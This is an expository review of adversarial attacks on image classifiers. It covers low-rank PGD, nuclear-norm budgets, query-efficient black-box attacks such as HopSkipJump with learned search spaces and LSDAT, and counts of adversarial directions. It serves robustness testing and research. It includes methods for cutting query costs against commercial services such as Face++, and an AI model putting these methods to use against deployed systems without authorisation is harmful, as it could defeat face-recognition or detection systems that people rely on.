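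The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, and the sum of their squares, called the energy, equals the squared L2 length of the matrix. Keeping only the first r components gives the closest matrix of rank r, so a matrix is "approximately low-rank" if the dropped components hold little energy. Photographs fit this description fairly well. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues found in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) that the first few of a CIFAR-10 image's 32 components hold most of its energy. This finding is about images, and does not establish whether harmful perturbations are also approximately low-rank.

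### How LoRa-PGD builds a perturbation

*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) introduced LoRa-PGD, a version of PGD that searches only low-rank perturbations. The name comes from LoRA, which fine-tunes large language models by learning small low-rank corrections to their weights. For each colour channel, the perturbation is a product UV, where U is an N × r matrix and V is an r × M matrix, so its rank is at most r.

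1. Fill one of the two matrices with random numbers and the other with zeros, so that the search starts at the original image.
2. Multiply U by V, scale the product to the L2 budget, add it to the image and clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to U and V, scale each to length 1, and add them to U and V.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then scale and clip one last time.

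If G is the gradient that ordinary PGD would use, the gradients for U and V are GVᵀ and UᵀG. Each round therefore takes about as long as a round of PGD. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, a batch of 100 images took 287 milliseconds, compared with 275 for PGD. The method does save storage at low ranks. At rank 3, U and V take up 19% of the space of a full CIFAR-10 perturbation, but at rank 16 they take up as much space as the full perturbation.

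Cho, Ko and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUNE* that clipping individual entries, as in step 4, can change a matrix's rank. A LoRa-PGD perturbation has rank r before clipping, but the change that reaches the network may have a higher rank if the image contains nearly black or nearly white pixels.

### How much a rank limit rules out

U and V together have r(N + M) entries, but r² of these are redundant because replacing U with UB and V with B⁻¹V, for any invertible r-by-r matrix B, gives the same product. A perturbation of rank r therefore has r(N + M − r) degrees of freedom per channel. For a 224-by-224 channel and r = 22, about 10% of full rank, that is 9,372 out of 50,176, or 19%. At half of full rank it is 75%, so limiting an attack to "50% rank" removes only a quarter of the degrees of freedom.

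The matrices of rank at most r do not form a subspace. For example, a matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, as does a matrix with its single 1 in the bottom right corner, but their sum has rank 2. Sums of rank-1 matrices can produce any matrix, so no fixed list of 9,372 directions covers the matrices of rank at most 22, and a tester cannot compute a basis once and reuse it. The theorems of Dohmatob and colleagues about shared subspaces also do not apply directly.

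For a linear score with gradient G, the best perturbation of rank r points along G truncated to its first r components, and it lowers the score by the budget times the length of the truncated gradient. The counterpart of alignment here is therefore the square root of the share of G's energy in those components.

This makes a rank limit less restrictive than a random subspace with the same number of degrees of freedom. If G is pure noise, the first 22 of its 224 components hold about 31% of its energy, by the Marchenko–Pastur law for the singular values of large random matrices. The alignment is then 0.56, and a rank-22 attack needs a perturbation about 1.8 times as long as an unrestricted one. An attack limited to a random subspace of 9,372 dimensions has an alignment of 0.43 and needs a perturbation 2.3 times as long. The rank-limited attack does better because it can fit its row patterns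 to each gradient, so if it does nearly as well as PGD, that is only weak evidence that harmful perturbations have low rank.

### Results at equal L2 size

Savostianova and colleagues compared the two attacks on 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used one normally trained model and four adversarially trained ones from RobustBench. Both attacks ran once, for ten steps, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by only about a sixth of one brightness level, so 8-bit rounding could remove most of the perturbation.

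The table shows robust accuracy for six of the ten models. Savostianova and colleagues define it as the share of images whose predicted class stays the same, which is one minus the fooling rate. In the "warm start" columns, the attack starts from the result of a single large gradient-sign step on the same model, truncated to the allowed rank, instead of a random point.

| Model | Full PGD | 10% rank, random start | 50% rank, random start | 10% rank, warm start | 50% rank, warm start |
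|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang2023 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Rice2020 | 69.8% | 75.2% | 71.7% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, Liu2023 | 67.5% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet, Salman2020 | 39.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 44.0% | 42.6% |

A tester who ran only the 10%-rank attack on Rice2020 would report that the model keeps its answer on 75.2% of images, but ordinary PGD shows that the true figure is at most 69.8%. PGD changed the answer on 30.2% of the images and the low-rank attack on 24.8%, so the restricted test missed at least 18% of the failures that PGD found. On Wang2023, the most robust model in the table, it missed at least 24%. The lower bound is only 6% on the standard CIFAR-10 model, because nearly any competent attack succeeds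 against it. The low-rank test is therefore least reliable on models that someone has tried to make robust, which are the ones people most want to test.

Part of this gap comes from the search rather than the rank limit. With a perfect search, accuracy could never rise as the rank limit loosens. Yet with a random start, Rice2020's accuracy was 71.6% at 40% rank and 71.7% at 50%. The difference is negligible, but it shows that the attack had stopped benefiting from a looser limit while accuracy was still almost two points higher than under PGD.

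The effect of the starting point is further evidence. If U starts random and V starts at zero, the gradient for U is zero, so the first round changes only V. The first perturbation is then proportional to UUᵀG, which is the gradient filtered through r random columns, and this filtering may discard much of it. A warm start avoids this and gave lower accuracy at every rank in the table. Savostianova and colleagues also tried starting from a gradient-sign attack on the standard model, which gave accuracies of 75.0% on Rice2020 and 44.9% on Salman2020 at 10% rank. None of these choices affected full PGD.

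Low-rank search can still be worth adding to PGD. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the warm-started 50%-rank attack left 1.0% of predictions unchanged and PGD left 1.8%, so the low-rank attack must have fooled the model on some images where PGD failed. Combining the two, as AutoAttack combines its four attacks, would tighten the bound. On the eight adversarially trained models, though, LoRa-PGD did not beat PGD at any rank or from any starting point. Both attacks also used few steps, and accuracy can fall substantially between 10 steps and 200, as it did for the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested.

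### Why the ranking reverses at equal nuclear norm

Savostianova and colleagues then repeated the comparison, measuring perturbation size by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), averaged over the colour channels. They scaled each low-rank perturbation to match the nuclear norm of the PGD perturbation. The low-rank attack now reduced accuracy more than PGD on every model. At 10% rank, accuracy fell to 50.8% on Rice2020 and 23.7% on Salman2020, compared with 69.8% and 39.9% under PGD.

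Much of this reversal follows from the change of measure. Suppose a perturbation has r equal singular values of size σ. Its nuclear norm is rσ, but its L2 length is only √r·σ, so

L2 length = nuclear norm / √r.

If two perturbations have flat spectra and the same nuclear norm, the L2 norm of a rank-22 perturbation is √(224/22), or about 3.2, times that of a rank-224 one. On CIFAR-10, the factor for rank 3 against rank 32 is about 3.3, which raises an L2 budget from 0.5 to about 1.6. For rank 16 the factor is 1.4. Real spectra are not flat, so these factors are only a guide, but the results follow the same order, with lower accuracy at lower rank. Rice2020's accuracy was 50.8% at 10% rank, 65.1% at 50% and 69.8% for full PGD.

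A nuclear-norm constraint favours low-rank perturbations regardless of what the network has learned. For a linear score, a rank-1 perturbation along the gradient's top singular component always achieves the largest change possible within a nuclear-norm ball.

Savostianova and colleagues suggest instead that the advantage comes from low-rank attacks concentrating on the more sensitive parts of the spectrum. Running PGD at the larger L2 budgets would separate this explanation from the effect of extra length, but they do not report such a test. A perfect search of the larger L2 ball would do at least as well as the low-rank attack.

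A nuclear-norm budget might still be reasonable if it matched what people can see, but there is little evidence that it does. Savostianova and colleagues looked at example CIFAR-10 images and judged the two kinds of attack similarly hard to notice.

The nuclear norm can also substitute for a rank limit. The set of matrices of rank at most r is awkward to search because it isn't convex, so the average of two members may lie outside it. A nuclear-norm ball is convex and favours low rank without requiring it. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) describes an earlier attack that searches this ball and produces perturbations that look like blurring. Because the ball contains perturbations of every rank, a test in it doesn't measure robustness to low-rank perturbations alone.

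### Do ordinary PGD perturbations have low rank?

Savostianova and colleagues got the idea for LoRa-PGD by comparing the singular values of each image before and after a PGD attack. Their plots of the relative changes showed that only part of the spectrum, mostly the small singular values, changed much. They concluded that the perturbations were approximately low-rank. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) draw the same inference from similar plots in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*.

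This inference does not hold in general. Take

X = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and δ = 0.1 · [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

Both singular values of δ are 0.1, so δ has full rank. Both singular values of X are 1, and those of X + δ are √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005. The perturbation is a tenth as large as X, but it rotates the singular vectors and barely changes the singular values, which grow by only half a percent. Shifting a 32-row photograph up by one row and moving the top row to the bottom leaves every singular value unchanged, because it only reorders the rows, but the difference between the two images can have a rank as high as 31.

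Conversely, a low-rank perturbation can change every singular value. Suppose X is a 2×2 matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.1 to all four entries is a rank-1 perturbation, but it changes the singular values from 1 and 2 to about 1.09 and 2.11.

Plots of relative change are also misleading because the same absolute shift is a larger fraction of a small singular value than of a large one. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, notes that a small perturbation δ shifts the singular value sᵢ by about uᵢᵀδvᵢ, and never by more than the largest singular value of δ. If singular values of 10 and 0.1 both shift by 0.05, the large one changes by 0.5% and the small one by 50%. The singular values of photographs fall steeply, so even random full-rank noise will mostly affect the small ones in relative terms.

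A large change in singular values also doesn't necessarily make a perturbation harmful. Soleymani and colleagues added four kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, all with the same L2 length before clipping, and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-56 with batch normalisation. The first kind changed only the singular values and kept the singular vectors. The second was independent noise in every pixel, which has full rank. The other two added the same random row to every row of the image, or the same random column to every column, and so had rank 1. Noise that changed only the singular values reduced accuracy the least by a wide margin, even though its entire length went into changing them. The other three kinds all reduced accuracy much more, whether they had rank 1 or full rank.

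Soleymani and colleagues argue that batch normalisation amplifies noise that adds new singular directions to an image. This explanation fits the pixel noise better than the row and column noise, which often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it in their own measurements. The results show that rank alone is a poor guide to how much harm a perturbation does, but because the perturbations were random, they don't show what an attacker could achieve at each rank.

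Decomposing a perturbation tests its rank directly. Cho and colleagues did this for perturbations designed to stop face-recognition networks from identifying people in portraits. They ran 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255 on portraits of 500 people, each 256 by 256 pixels. They then computed the SVD of every colour channel and counted the singular values above a threshold that statisticians use to separate structure from random noise. The median count was 11 out of 256, and those components held only 27.5% of the energy on average. In pure noise, the first 11 components would hold about 15%, so the perturbations do have some low-rank structure, but nearly three quarters of their energy lies outside it.

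That result concerns faces and an L∞ budget, and the balance may differ for other data or budgets. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of fixed L2 length had a smaller nuclear norm for adversarially trained models than for standard ones, which means that fewer components held most of the energy. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) gives a possible reason. It found that normally trained networks are sensitive to the higher-rank features of images and that adversarial training shifts them towards low-rank ones.

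### Later tests of low-rank attacks

A later doctoral thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning* (Savostianova, 2025), reports that training on low-rank perturbations can make models more robust. An attack used for training can be weaker than one used for testing, as long as it takes little compute and the resulting model resists stronger attacks.

In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) used LoRa-PGD as a baseline on a harder task, which was to find one perturbation per video that would stop a detector from finding people and objects in any frame. On street-camera footage from Coldwater, Michigan, the number of detections fell to 48% of the original at 10% rank, 41% at 50% and 34% at full rank. The 10%-rank perturbations had about half the nuclear norm of the others, so their smaller size may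 explain some of the difference.

Their own attack, which penalises the nuclear norm instead of fixing the rank, reduced detections to 19% on the same footage and to 6% on a set of surveillance videos. When they kept only one singular component per channel (rank 1), detections fell to 42% and 45%. On the surveillance videos, a rank-1 test would have made the detector look several times more reliable than it was.

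Cho and colleagues report the most favourable result for a rank limit. They truncated the perturbation after every step of the attack and measured how often a face recogniser not used in the attack failed to match the altered portrait to another photograph of the same person. The failure rate was 86.1% without truncation, 85.5% with 11 components per channel, and 88.3% with 20. The rank-11 perturbations were also about a third smaller in L2 norm than the untruncated ones. Much of what truncation removes evidently contributes little to an attack that has to transfer to an unknown model.

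Low rank may not be the reason, however. Truncation to rank 11 also cut the share of the perturbations' energy in fine, pixel-to-pixel variation from 52.6% to 21.7%. Cho and colleagues tried removing this variation directly, by slightly blurring the perturbation after each step with no rank limit. The failure rate rose to 93.4%, and the perturbations were even shorter.

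## A learned search space for models that can only be queried

Truncating or blurring a perturbation requires a gradient, which a tester who can only query a deployed model has to infer from its outputs. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes score-based query tests, which use the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based ones, which use only the predicted label.

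Both kinds of attack can take many queries, since estimating a single gradient one pixel value at a time takes about 150,000 and an attack needs many gradients. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial services charge for queries and may treat a burst of them as an intrusion. They propose to save queries by searching only directions that a neural network has learned from the gradients of other models, arguing that harmful perturbations have low rank. The method works well in their experiments, but their argument treats different kinds of low dimension as the same.

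### How HopSkipJump uses its queries

Most of these experiments build on HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020) introduced. The attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong.

1. On the line between the current image and the original, find the point where the label changes. A binary search needs only a few queries for this.
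2. From that boundary point, send B copies of the image, each with a different small random perturbation u. Count u as positive if the label stays wrong and as negative if the correct label comes back. The average of the signed perturbations estimates the direction of the gradient.
3. Take a step in that direction, further into the wrong region, and return to step 1.

Step 2 uses most of the queries. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, worked out how accurate the estimate is when the random perturbations come from an n-dimensional subspace. They assume that the perturbations are at right angles to one another and so small that the boundary looks flat. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one, is then

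c · ρ · √(B/n),

where ρ is the alignment of the subspace with the gradient and c is about 0.8 when n is large.

For a search of the whole space, ρ is 1 and n is 150,528, so 100 queries give a cosine of only about 0.02. A random subspace does no better, because its lower alignment, about √(n/d), cancels the benefit of having fewer dimensions. Restricting the search helps only if the subspace is better aligned than a random one. Li and colleagues report an alignment of 0.5 for subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions (9,408), compared with 0.25 for a random subspace of that size. By the formula, this doubles the cosine to about 0.04, though they report a cosine of around 0.06. An unrestricted search would need 400 queries to reach 0.04.

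With enough queries, an unrestricted estimate becomes better than one made inside the subspace. The cosine of the subspace estimate cannot exceed the alignment, here 0.5. By the same formula, an unrestricted estimate reaches 0.5 after about 59,000 queries and continues to improve. Restriction can therefore strengthen a test limited to a few thousand queries, but it weakens one with unlimited queries. A smaller search space isn't always better, so the best size also has to be found. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* that this kind of estimate has an optimal scale.

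### The argument from the Jacobian

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect harmful perturbations to occupy a small space. Suppose a network gives C scores, one per class. Its Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with C rows, and row j is the gradient of the score for class j. Let y be the true class, k the class with the next-highest score, and m = f_y(x) − f_k(x) the true class's lead. A small perturbation δ changes each score by roughly the dot product of δ with that score's gradient, so class k catches up when

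w·δ ≥ m, where w = J_k(x) − J_y(x).

The product w·δ can't exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖, and equals it only when δ points along w. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer is therefore

δ* = m·w/‖w‖²,

with length m/‖w‖. Since w is the difference of two rows of the Jacobian, δ* lies in the space spanned by the rows, which has at most C dimensions. For an ImageNet model, that is at most 1,000 of 150,528. Liu and colleagues add that the gradient at every step of PGD is also a combination of the Jacobian's rows, and conclude that adversarial perturbations are "inherently low-rank".

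The derivation wrongly assumes that the class with the next-highest score is always the easiest to reach. A class whose score is 1 lower, with ‖w‖ = 1, is at a distance of 1, while a class whose score is 2 lower, with ‖w‖ = 4, is at a distance of only 0.5. The bound still holds because the perturbation towards either class lies in the row space.

The bound is of very little use to a tester. The linear argument already shows that the answer for a single input lies on the line through w, whatever the number of classes. To restrict a test, the tester needs a space that is known in advance and works for new inputs, but the row space changes from input to input. If 151 ImageNet photographs had unrelated row spaces of 1,000 dimensions each, those spaces together could fill the whole input space. The Jacobian bound doesn't show whether real photographs share directions, so that has to be measured.

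The row space also changes during an attack. After the first step, the gradient comes from the Jacobian at x + δ. This differs from the Jacobian at x if the score curves between the two points or, in a piecewise linear network, if the image crosses into another linear piece. Each step can add up to C new dimensions. Liu and colleagues ran one of their attacks for 1,000 steps. Even with 200 classes, that gives a bound of 200,000 dimensions, which is more than the input has.

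Some attacks also leave the row space of a single step. Under an L∞ budget, PGD replaces each gradient component with its sign. In the two-pixel classifier with gradient (3, 4), the row space is the line through (3, 4), but the sign step is (1, 1), which isn't on that line. Clipping pixel values to the allowed range can also push a perturbation out of the space.

Finally, the bound does not limit a perturbation's matrix rank. For example, if a linear classifier's gradient, laid out as a grid, has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, all the smallest perturbations lie on one line in input space but have full matrix rank. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use the Jacobian argument to suggest that adversarial training could save memory by storing each perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. This saving requires low matrix rank, so it needs separate evidence. The bound also assumes few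 outputs, so it barely restricts perturbations for segmentation models, which label every pixel.

The row space is still useful to someone who can compute it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua et al., 2025) builds white-box attacks by repeatedly combining singular vectors of the Jacobian. The attack tries to put a model's top answers (up to 30) in a chosen order, and it beat the previous best method on four ImageNet models. A tester with only query access can't compute these vectors and needs a substitute.

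### The measurements of rank

Liu and colleagues also looked directly for low rank in the perturbations. They attacked 1,000 random images in each of several settings and compared each image's singular values before and after the attack. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet, and about 80% for CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. These figures don't establish that the perturbations had low rank, because a full-rank perturbation can leave singular values almost unchanged, as in the rotation example in the previous section.

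In a second, more informative measurement, Liu and colleagues took perturbations from the C&W attack, a white-box method that looks for small successful perturbations, and rebuilt them from only the top 20% of singular values. The median L2 length rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they probably scaled the truncated perturbations up until the model was fooled again, though they don't describe this step.

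If so, the result is decent evidence of approximately low matrix rank. For a linear score, a 7% increase in length means that the top fifth of the singular values held about 87% of the energy. In pure noise they would hold about 54%, and the length would have to rise by 37%, to about 3.1. But this is evidence about the rank of individual perturbations, and the attack that Liu and colleagues then build doesn't limit matrix rank.

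### Learning directions from another model

The method needs a reference model whose gradients the tester can compute, and some images to run through it. The main experiments used DenseNet-121 and 9,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues computed the gradient and a masked copy that emphasises the pixels most important to the model's output, as identified by an explanation method such as GradCAM. They trained an autoencoder on both. Its encoder compresses an input into a smaller set of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them.

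After training, the tester needs only the decoder, which turns random settings into full-size patterns that resemble gradients. These patterns replace the random perturbations in step 2 of HopSkipJump, and the rest of the attack stays the same. Other query attacks also rely on random perturbations, so the decoder can be used in them the same way.

The patterns form a curved family, because adding two usually gives something the decoder can't produce. The final perturbation doesn't have to belong to this family, because HopSkipJump averages many patterns and starts from the difference between two photographs, which didn't come from the decoder. The method guides the search without shrinking the perturbation set, so its results are upper bounds on robust accuracy in the whole L2 ball.

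The reference model's gradient at the image under test is a poor estimate of the queried model's gradient, because the gradients of two models at the same image are almost at right angles. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports average cosines of 0.016 and 0.002 for different pairs of models. Even the higher figure is slightly lower than the cosine HopSkipJump gets from 100 queries. An autoencoder trained on thousands of gradients can instead learn what gradients tend to look like, and the attack can then use queries to find the right one.

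Li, Li and colleagues used a similar design earlier, in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (2021). They trained an autoencoder on gradients from five reference models and used its decoder in a HopSkipJump-type attack. Liu and colleagues don't cite this work. They add the explanation masks and test more attacks and more kinds of training data.

### Results on 100 images per setting

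The table shows how HopSkipJump performed with unrestricted random perturbations and with patterns from the decoder (using GradCAM masks). Distance is the median L2 length of the smallest successful perturbation. For each search, accuracy is the share of images the model initially classified correctly for which that search found no successful perturbation with an L2 length of 2 or less. A perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 1.3 brightness levels.

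| Model under test | Distance, unrestricted | Distance, learned | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 39% | 20% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 51% | 31% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 66% | 20% |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 73% | 59% |
| CUB-200, adversarially trained (TRADES) | 2.95 | 0.88 | 74% | 24% |
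| CUB-200, defensive distillation | 2.65 | 1.16 | 57% | 28% |

The learned search space helped most on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Unrestricted HopSkipJump took about 10,000 queries to reduce the model's accuracy to 66%, and the learned version took fewer than 1,000. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 kinds of car, the distance fell by only 15%.

Each setting used 100 images, apart from an extra sample of 1,000 for the vision transformer. With 100 images, an accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points. The difference on CUB-200 is far too large to be chance, but the 14-point difference on Stanford Cars is less certain.

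Liu and colleagues attribute the large gain on CUB-200 to the dataset's narrow subject. They argue that a model that sees only birds relies on fewer features, so its perturbations have lower rank. But Stanford Cars is just as narrow and had the smallest gain. The number of classes, which sets the Jacobian bound, doesn't explain the pattern either. The bound is practically the same for birds and cars and five times higher for ImageNet, where the gains fell in between. The models for birds and cars also had different architectures, so the cause remains unclear.

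The choice of images for training the autoencoder mattered little. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, unrestricted HopSkipJump needed a median distance of 1.81. With an autoencoder trained on ImageNet gradients, the distance was 0.58, and with one trained on gradients from photographs of celebrities' faces, it was 0.75. Training on gradients from as few as 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 0.72. The decoder had probably learned properties shared by gradients on most photographs, such as smoothness, more than anything about birds. In 2020, Li and colleagues had got similar gains from low-frequency patterns, without a reference model. Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with such patterns, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributes.

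The results for TRADES, a form of adversarial training, show that a weak search can hide how little a defense helps. Under unrestricted HopSkipJump, the distance was 2.95 for the adversarially trained bird classifier and 2.64 for the ordinary one, which suggests a modest benefit. Under the learned search, the distances were 0.88 and 0.82, so the benefit nearly disappeared. Liu and colleagues present this as a success for the attack, but it may also mean that the adversarial training had largely failed. The learned search lowered accuracy less on two ImageNet models trained against L∞ perturbations, from 58% to 47% and from 76% to 59%, at a budget of 4/255.

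An ineffective attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. On the same vision transformer, Sign-Opt, another decision-based attack, needed a median distance of 5.57, compared with 1.63 for HopSkipJump. A tester who ran only Sign-Opt would have thought the model more than three times as robust. Learned patterns reduced Sign-Opt's distance to 1.71. On CUB-200, they reduced the distance for Bandits, a score-based attack from *Prior Convictions* (2018), from 11.18 to 2.73. Much of the gain comes from repairing a search that was failing, which is useful to a tester but reveals little about the shape of the set of failures.

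Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks and reached two conclusions that fit these results. Score-based attacks that use a surrogate model needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations, and some architectures, including the transformer ViT-B/16, were harder to attack by queries than older ones such as ResNet-50. A model that withstands a limited number of queries may have few failures near the tested inputs, or the search may be slow to find them.

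### Principal components against the autoencoder

Liu and colleagues tested whether principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the linear subspace that best fits a set of vectors, could replace the autoencoder. It could if a few thousand fixed directions contained most harmful perturbations. They used the same 9,000 photographs and the same reference model, and kept 9,024 components. The PCA attack did about as well as unrestricted HopSkipJump, while the autoencoder attack did much better, even when the autoencoder was trained without the explanation masks.

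This is the most direct evidence in their work about which kind of low-dimensional structure matters. It favours a curved family over a fixed linear subspace learned from these gradients. It also weakens the Jacobian argument, which is about linear spaces.

The comparison put PCA at a disadvantage, though. A set of 9,000 gradients, one per photograph, spans at most 9,000 dimensions, so keeping 9,024 components discards nothing. The "principal" components then span all the gradients, noise included, plus some arbitrary directions. If new gradients are no better aligned with that span than with a random subspace, the formula from *QEBA* predicts no improvement over unrestricted search, which is what Liu and colleagues found.

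PCA worked with more data. Li and colleagues computed 9,408 components from gradients on 280,000 ImageNet images, averaged over five models, and used them to attack a ResNet-18. An attack succeeded if it gave the image a chosen wrong label with a mean squared error of at most 0.001, an L2 length of about 12. After 5,000 queries, the PCA version had succeeded on 36% of 50 image pairs, compared with 16% for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 98% and 84%. Low-frequency patterns did about as well as PCA, and Li and colleagues suspected that even 280,000 images were too few to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions.

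The autoencoder may therefore have done better because it needs less training data. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over the image, so each gradient provides thousands of examples of local texture. PCA has to learn every pixel position separately. A linear autoencoder with the same layers would also reuse its filters but would lack the curvature, so comparing the two autoencoders would show which property matters. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

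Li and colleagues (2021) prove that for any linear search space there is a curved one with a better guaranteed estimate of the gradient, provided that the score itself is curved, but they have no method that is sure to find it. Their experiments don't settle which kind is better overall, because each won in some settings. One curved version used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce patterns that a second network can't distinguish from real gradients. On a face dataset, it needed a few hundred queries to reach a distance that took the other restricted attacks more than a thousand and HopSkipJump more than ten thousand. On data with more complicated gradients, it made quick progress and then stalled at larger perturbations.

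A milder version of this trade-off appeared on Face++, a commercial service that judges whether two photographs show the same person. The attacks used decoders trained on ImageNet gradients, with no knowledge of the service's model or training data. All six restricted attacks, linear and curved, produced smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. The curved ones improved faster but ended with slightly larger perturbations than the linear ones.

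Services like Face++ accept 8-bit images, and HopSkipJump's test perturbations are so small that rounding distorts them. When Li and colleagues (2020) attacked Face++, they rounded each image before sending it and averaged the perturbations that remained after rounding instead of the original ones.

### When a narrow search stops paying

*LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021), an older attack, shows more clearly how the value of a restriction depends on the number of queries. It assumes low-rank structure in the image but not in the perturbation. The attack splits the original photograph and one from another class each into a low-rank part, which holds most of the smooth background, and a sparse part, whose few nonzero entries pick out edges and details. It keeps the original's low-rank part and gradually replaces its sparse part with the other photograph's, querying the model after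 each step. If the label doesn't change, it tries another photograph, up to a limit of 100.

LSDAT searches a single line per photograph and needs no gradient estimate. Within an L2 budget of 20, ten times the budget in the table above, it fooled a ResNet-50 on 75.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, using 36 queries on average. HopSkipJump fooled it on 28.4% and used 877. These query averages cover only successful attacks. With one query per image, LSDAT still fooled the model on 25.8% of images, while HopSkipJump can't complete its first gradient estimate with so few.

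The results also give some evidence of the shared directions discussed earlier. In a version of the attack that records which photographs worked before, a single photograph accounted for 46.8% of 384 successful attacks, and five accounted for 86.7%. Replacing an image's details with those of one photograph evidently changes the model's answer on many unrelated images.

The ranking changes completely when the attacks get more queries. Liu and colleagues ran a later version of LSDAT on their EfficientNet model, with enough queries for the attacks to level off. Its median distance was 16.33, and the model kept 97% accuracy within the budget of 2. On the same model, unrestricted HopSkipJump reached a distance of 2.05, and the version with learned patterns reached 1.40. The line between two sparse parts seldom passes close to the nearest failure, and more queries along that line can't bring it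 closer. A tester with 50 queries per image would learn more from LSDAT, but one with 10,000 who used only LSDAT would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

A tester who cannot query the model has to rely on transfer from a surrogate. Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need*, also use a low-rank and sparse split, but apply it to the surrogate's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute from the image. Their method, LRS-Attack, treats the low-rank part as the broad meaning of the image and the sparse part as local detail. It targets the sparse part in early layers, both parts in middle layers, and the low-rank part in deep layers. This is meant to avoid perturbations that exploit quirks of the surrogate and fail on other models. They report that their attack transfers better than earlier ones to convolutional networks, transformers and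 defended models. The low-rank structure is in the features, so the resulting pixel perturbation can still have any rank.

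## Measuring how many directions are adversarial

A search along a few well-chosen directions can find failures quickly, but it doesn't show how many other directions also contain them. That number depends on whether one counts the directions the score is sensitive to or the perpendicular perturbations that succeed. A linear score is sensitive to only one direction, its gradient. But if an input lies at distance m from the decision boundary and the L2 budget is ε, a perturbation of length ε succeeds whenever its cosine similarity with the gradient is at least m/ε. The squared cosine similarities of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so up to (ε/m)² perpendicular perturbations can all succeed. If m is a tenth of ε, the limit is 100.

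*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses this kind of construction to count harmful directions around an input. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a count for Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using L∞ perturbations and stopping the search at 100 directions. For 30% of the test images, the search found more than 50 perpendicular perturbations that each changed the network's answer. On an adversarially trained version at the larger budgets, the search found no harmful direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of images, probably because the gradient had become misleading. For most of the remaining images, it found at least 90.

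### The size of a class region

These counts describe the surroundings of one image. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measures the whole region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The method relies on the fact that two flat sets in a D-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't.

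Fort and colleagues took a random flat slice through a training image of one class and searched it for an input that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% confidence. On CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find one, which puts the effective dimension of every class region above 3,000 out of 3,072. The search didn't limit how far the input could be from the image, so the result shows that the regions extend almost everywhere, but not that they come close to every photograph.

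In 2026, researchers estimated the dimension by sampling instead. They called the region the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. To draw a sample, they started from an image of random noise, repeatedly moved it along the gradient that raises the class's probability, and stopped when the confidence passed a threshold (80% for ImageNet). They then measured how the samples spread out, in two ways:

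- **Participation ratio.** This is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, it equals k.
- **Nearest neighbours.** For each sample, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In a d-dimensional set, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. Accurate estimates need exponentially many samples, so for networks the method gives only a lower bound.

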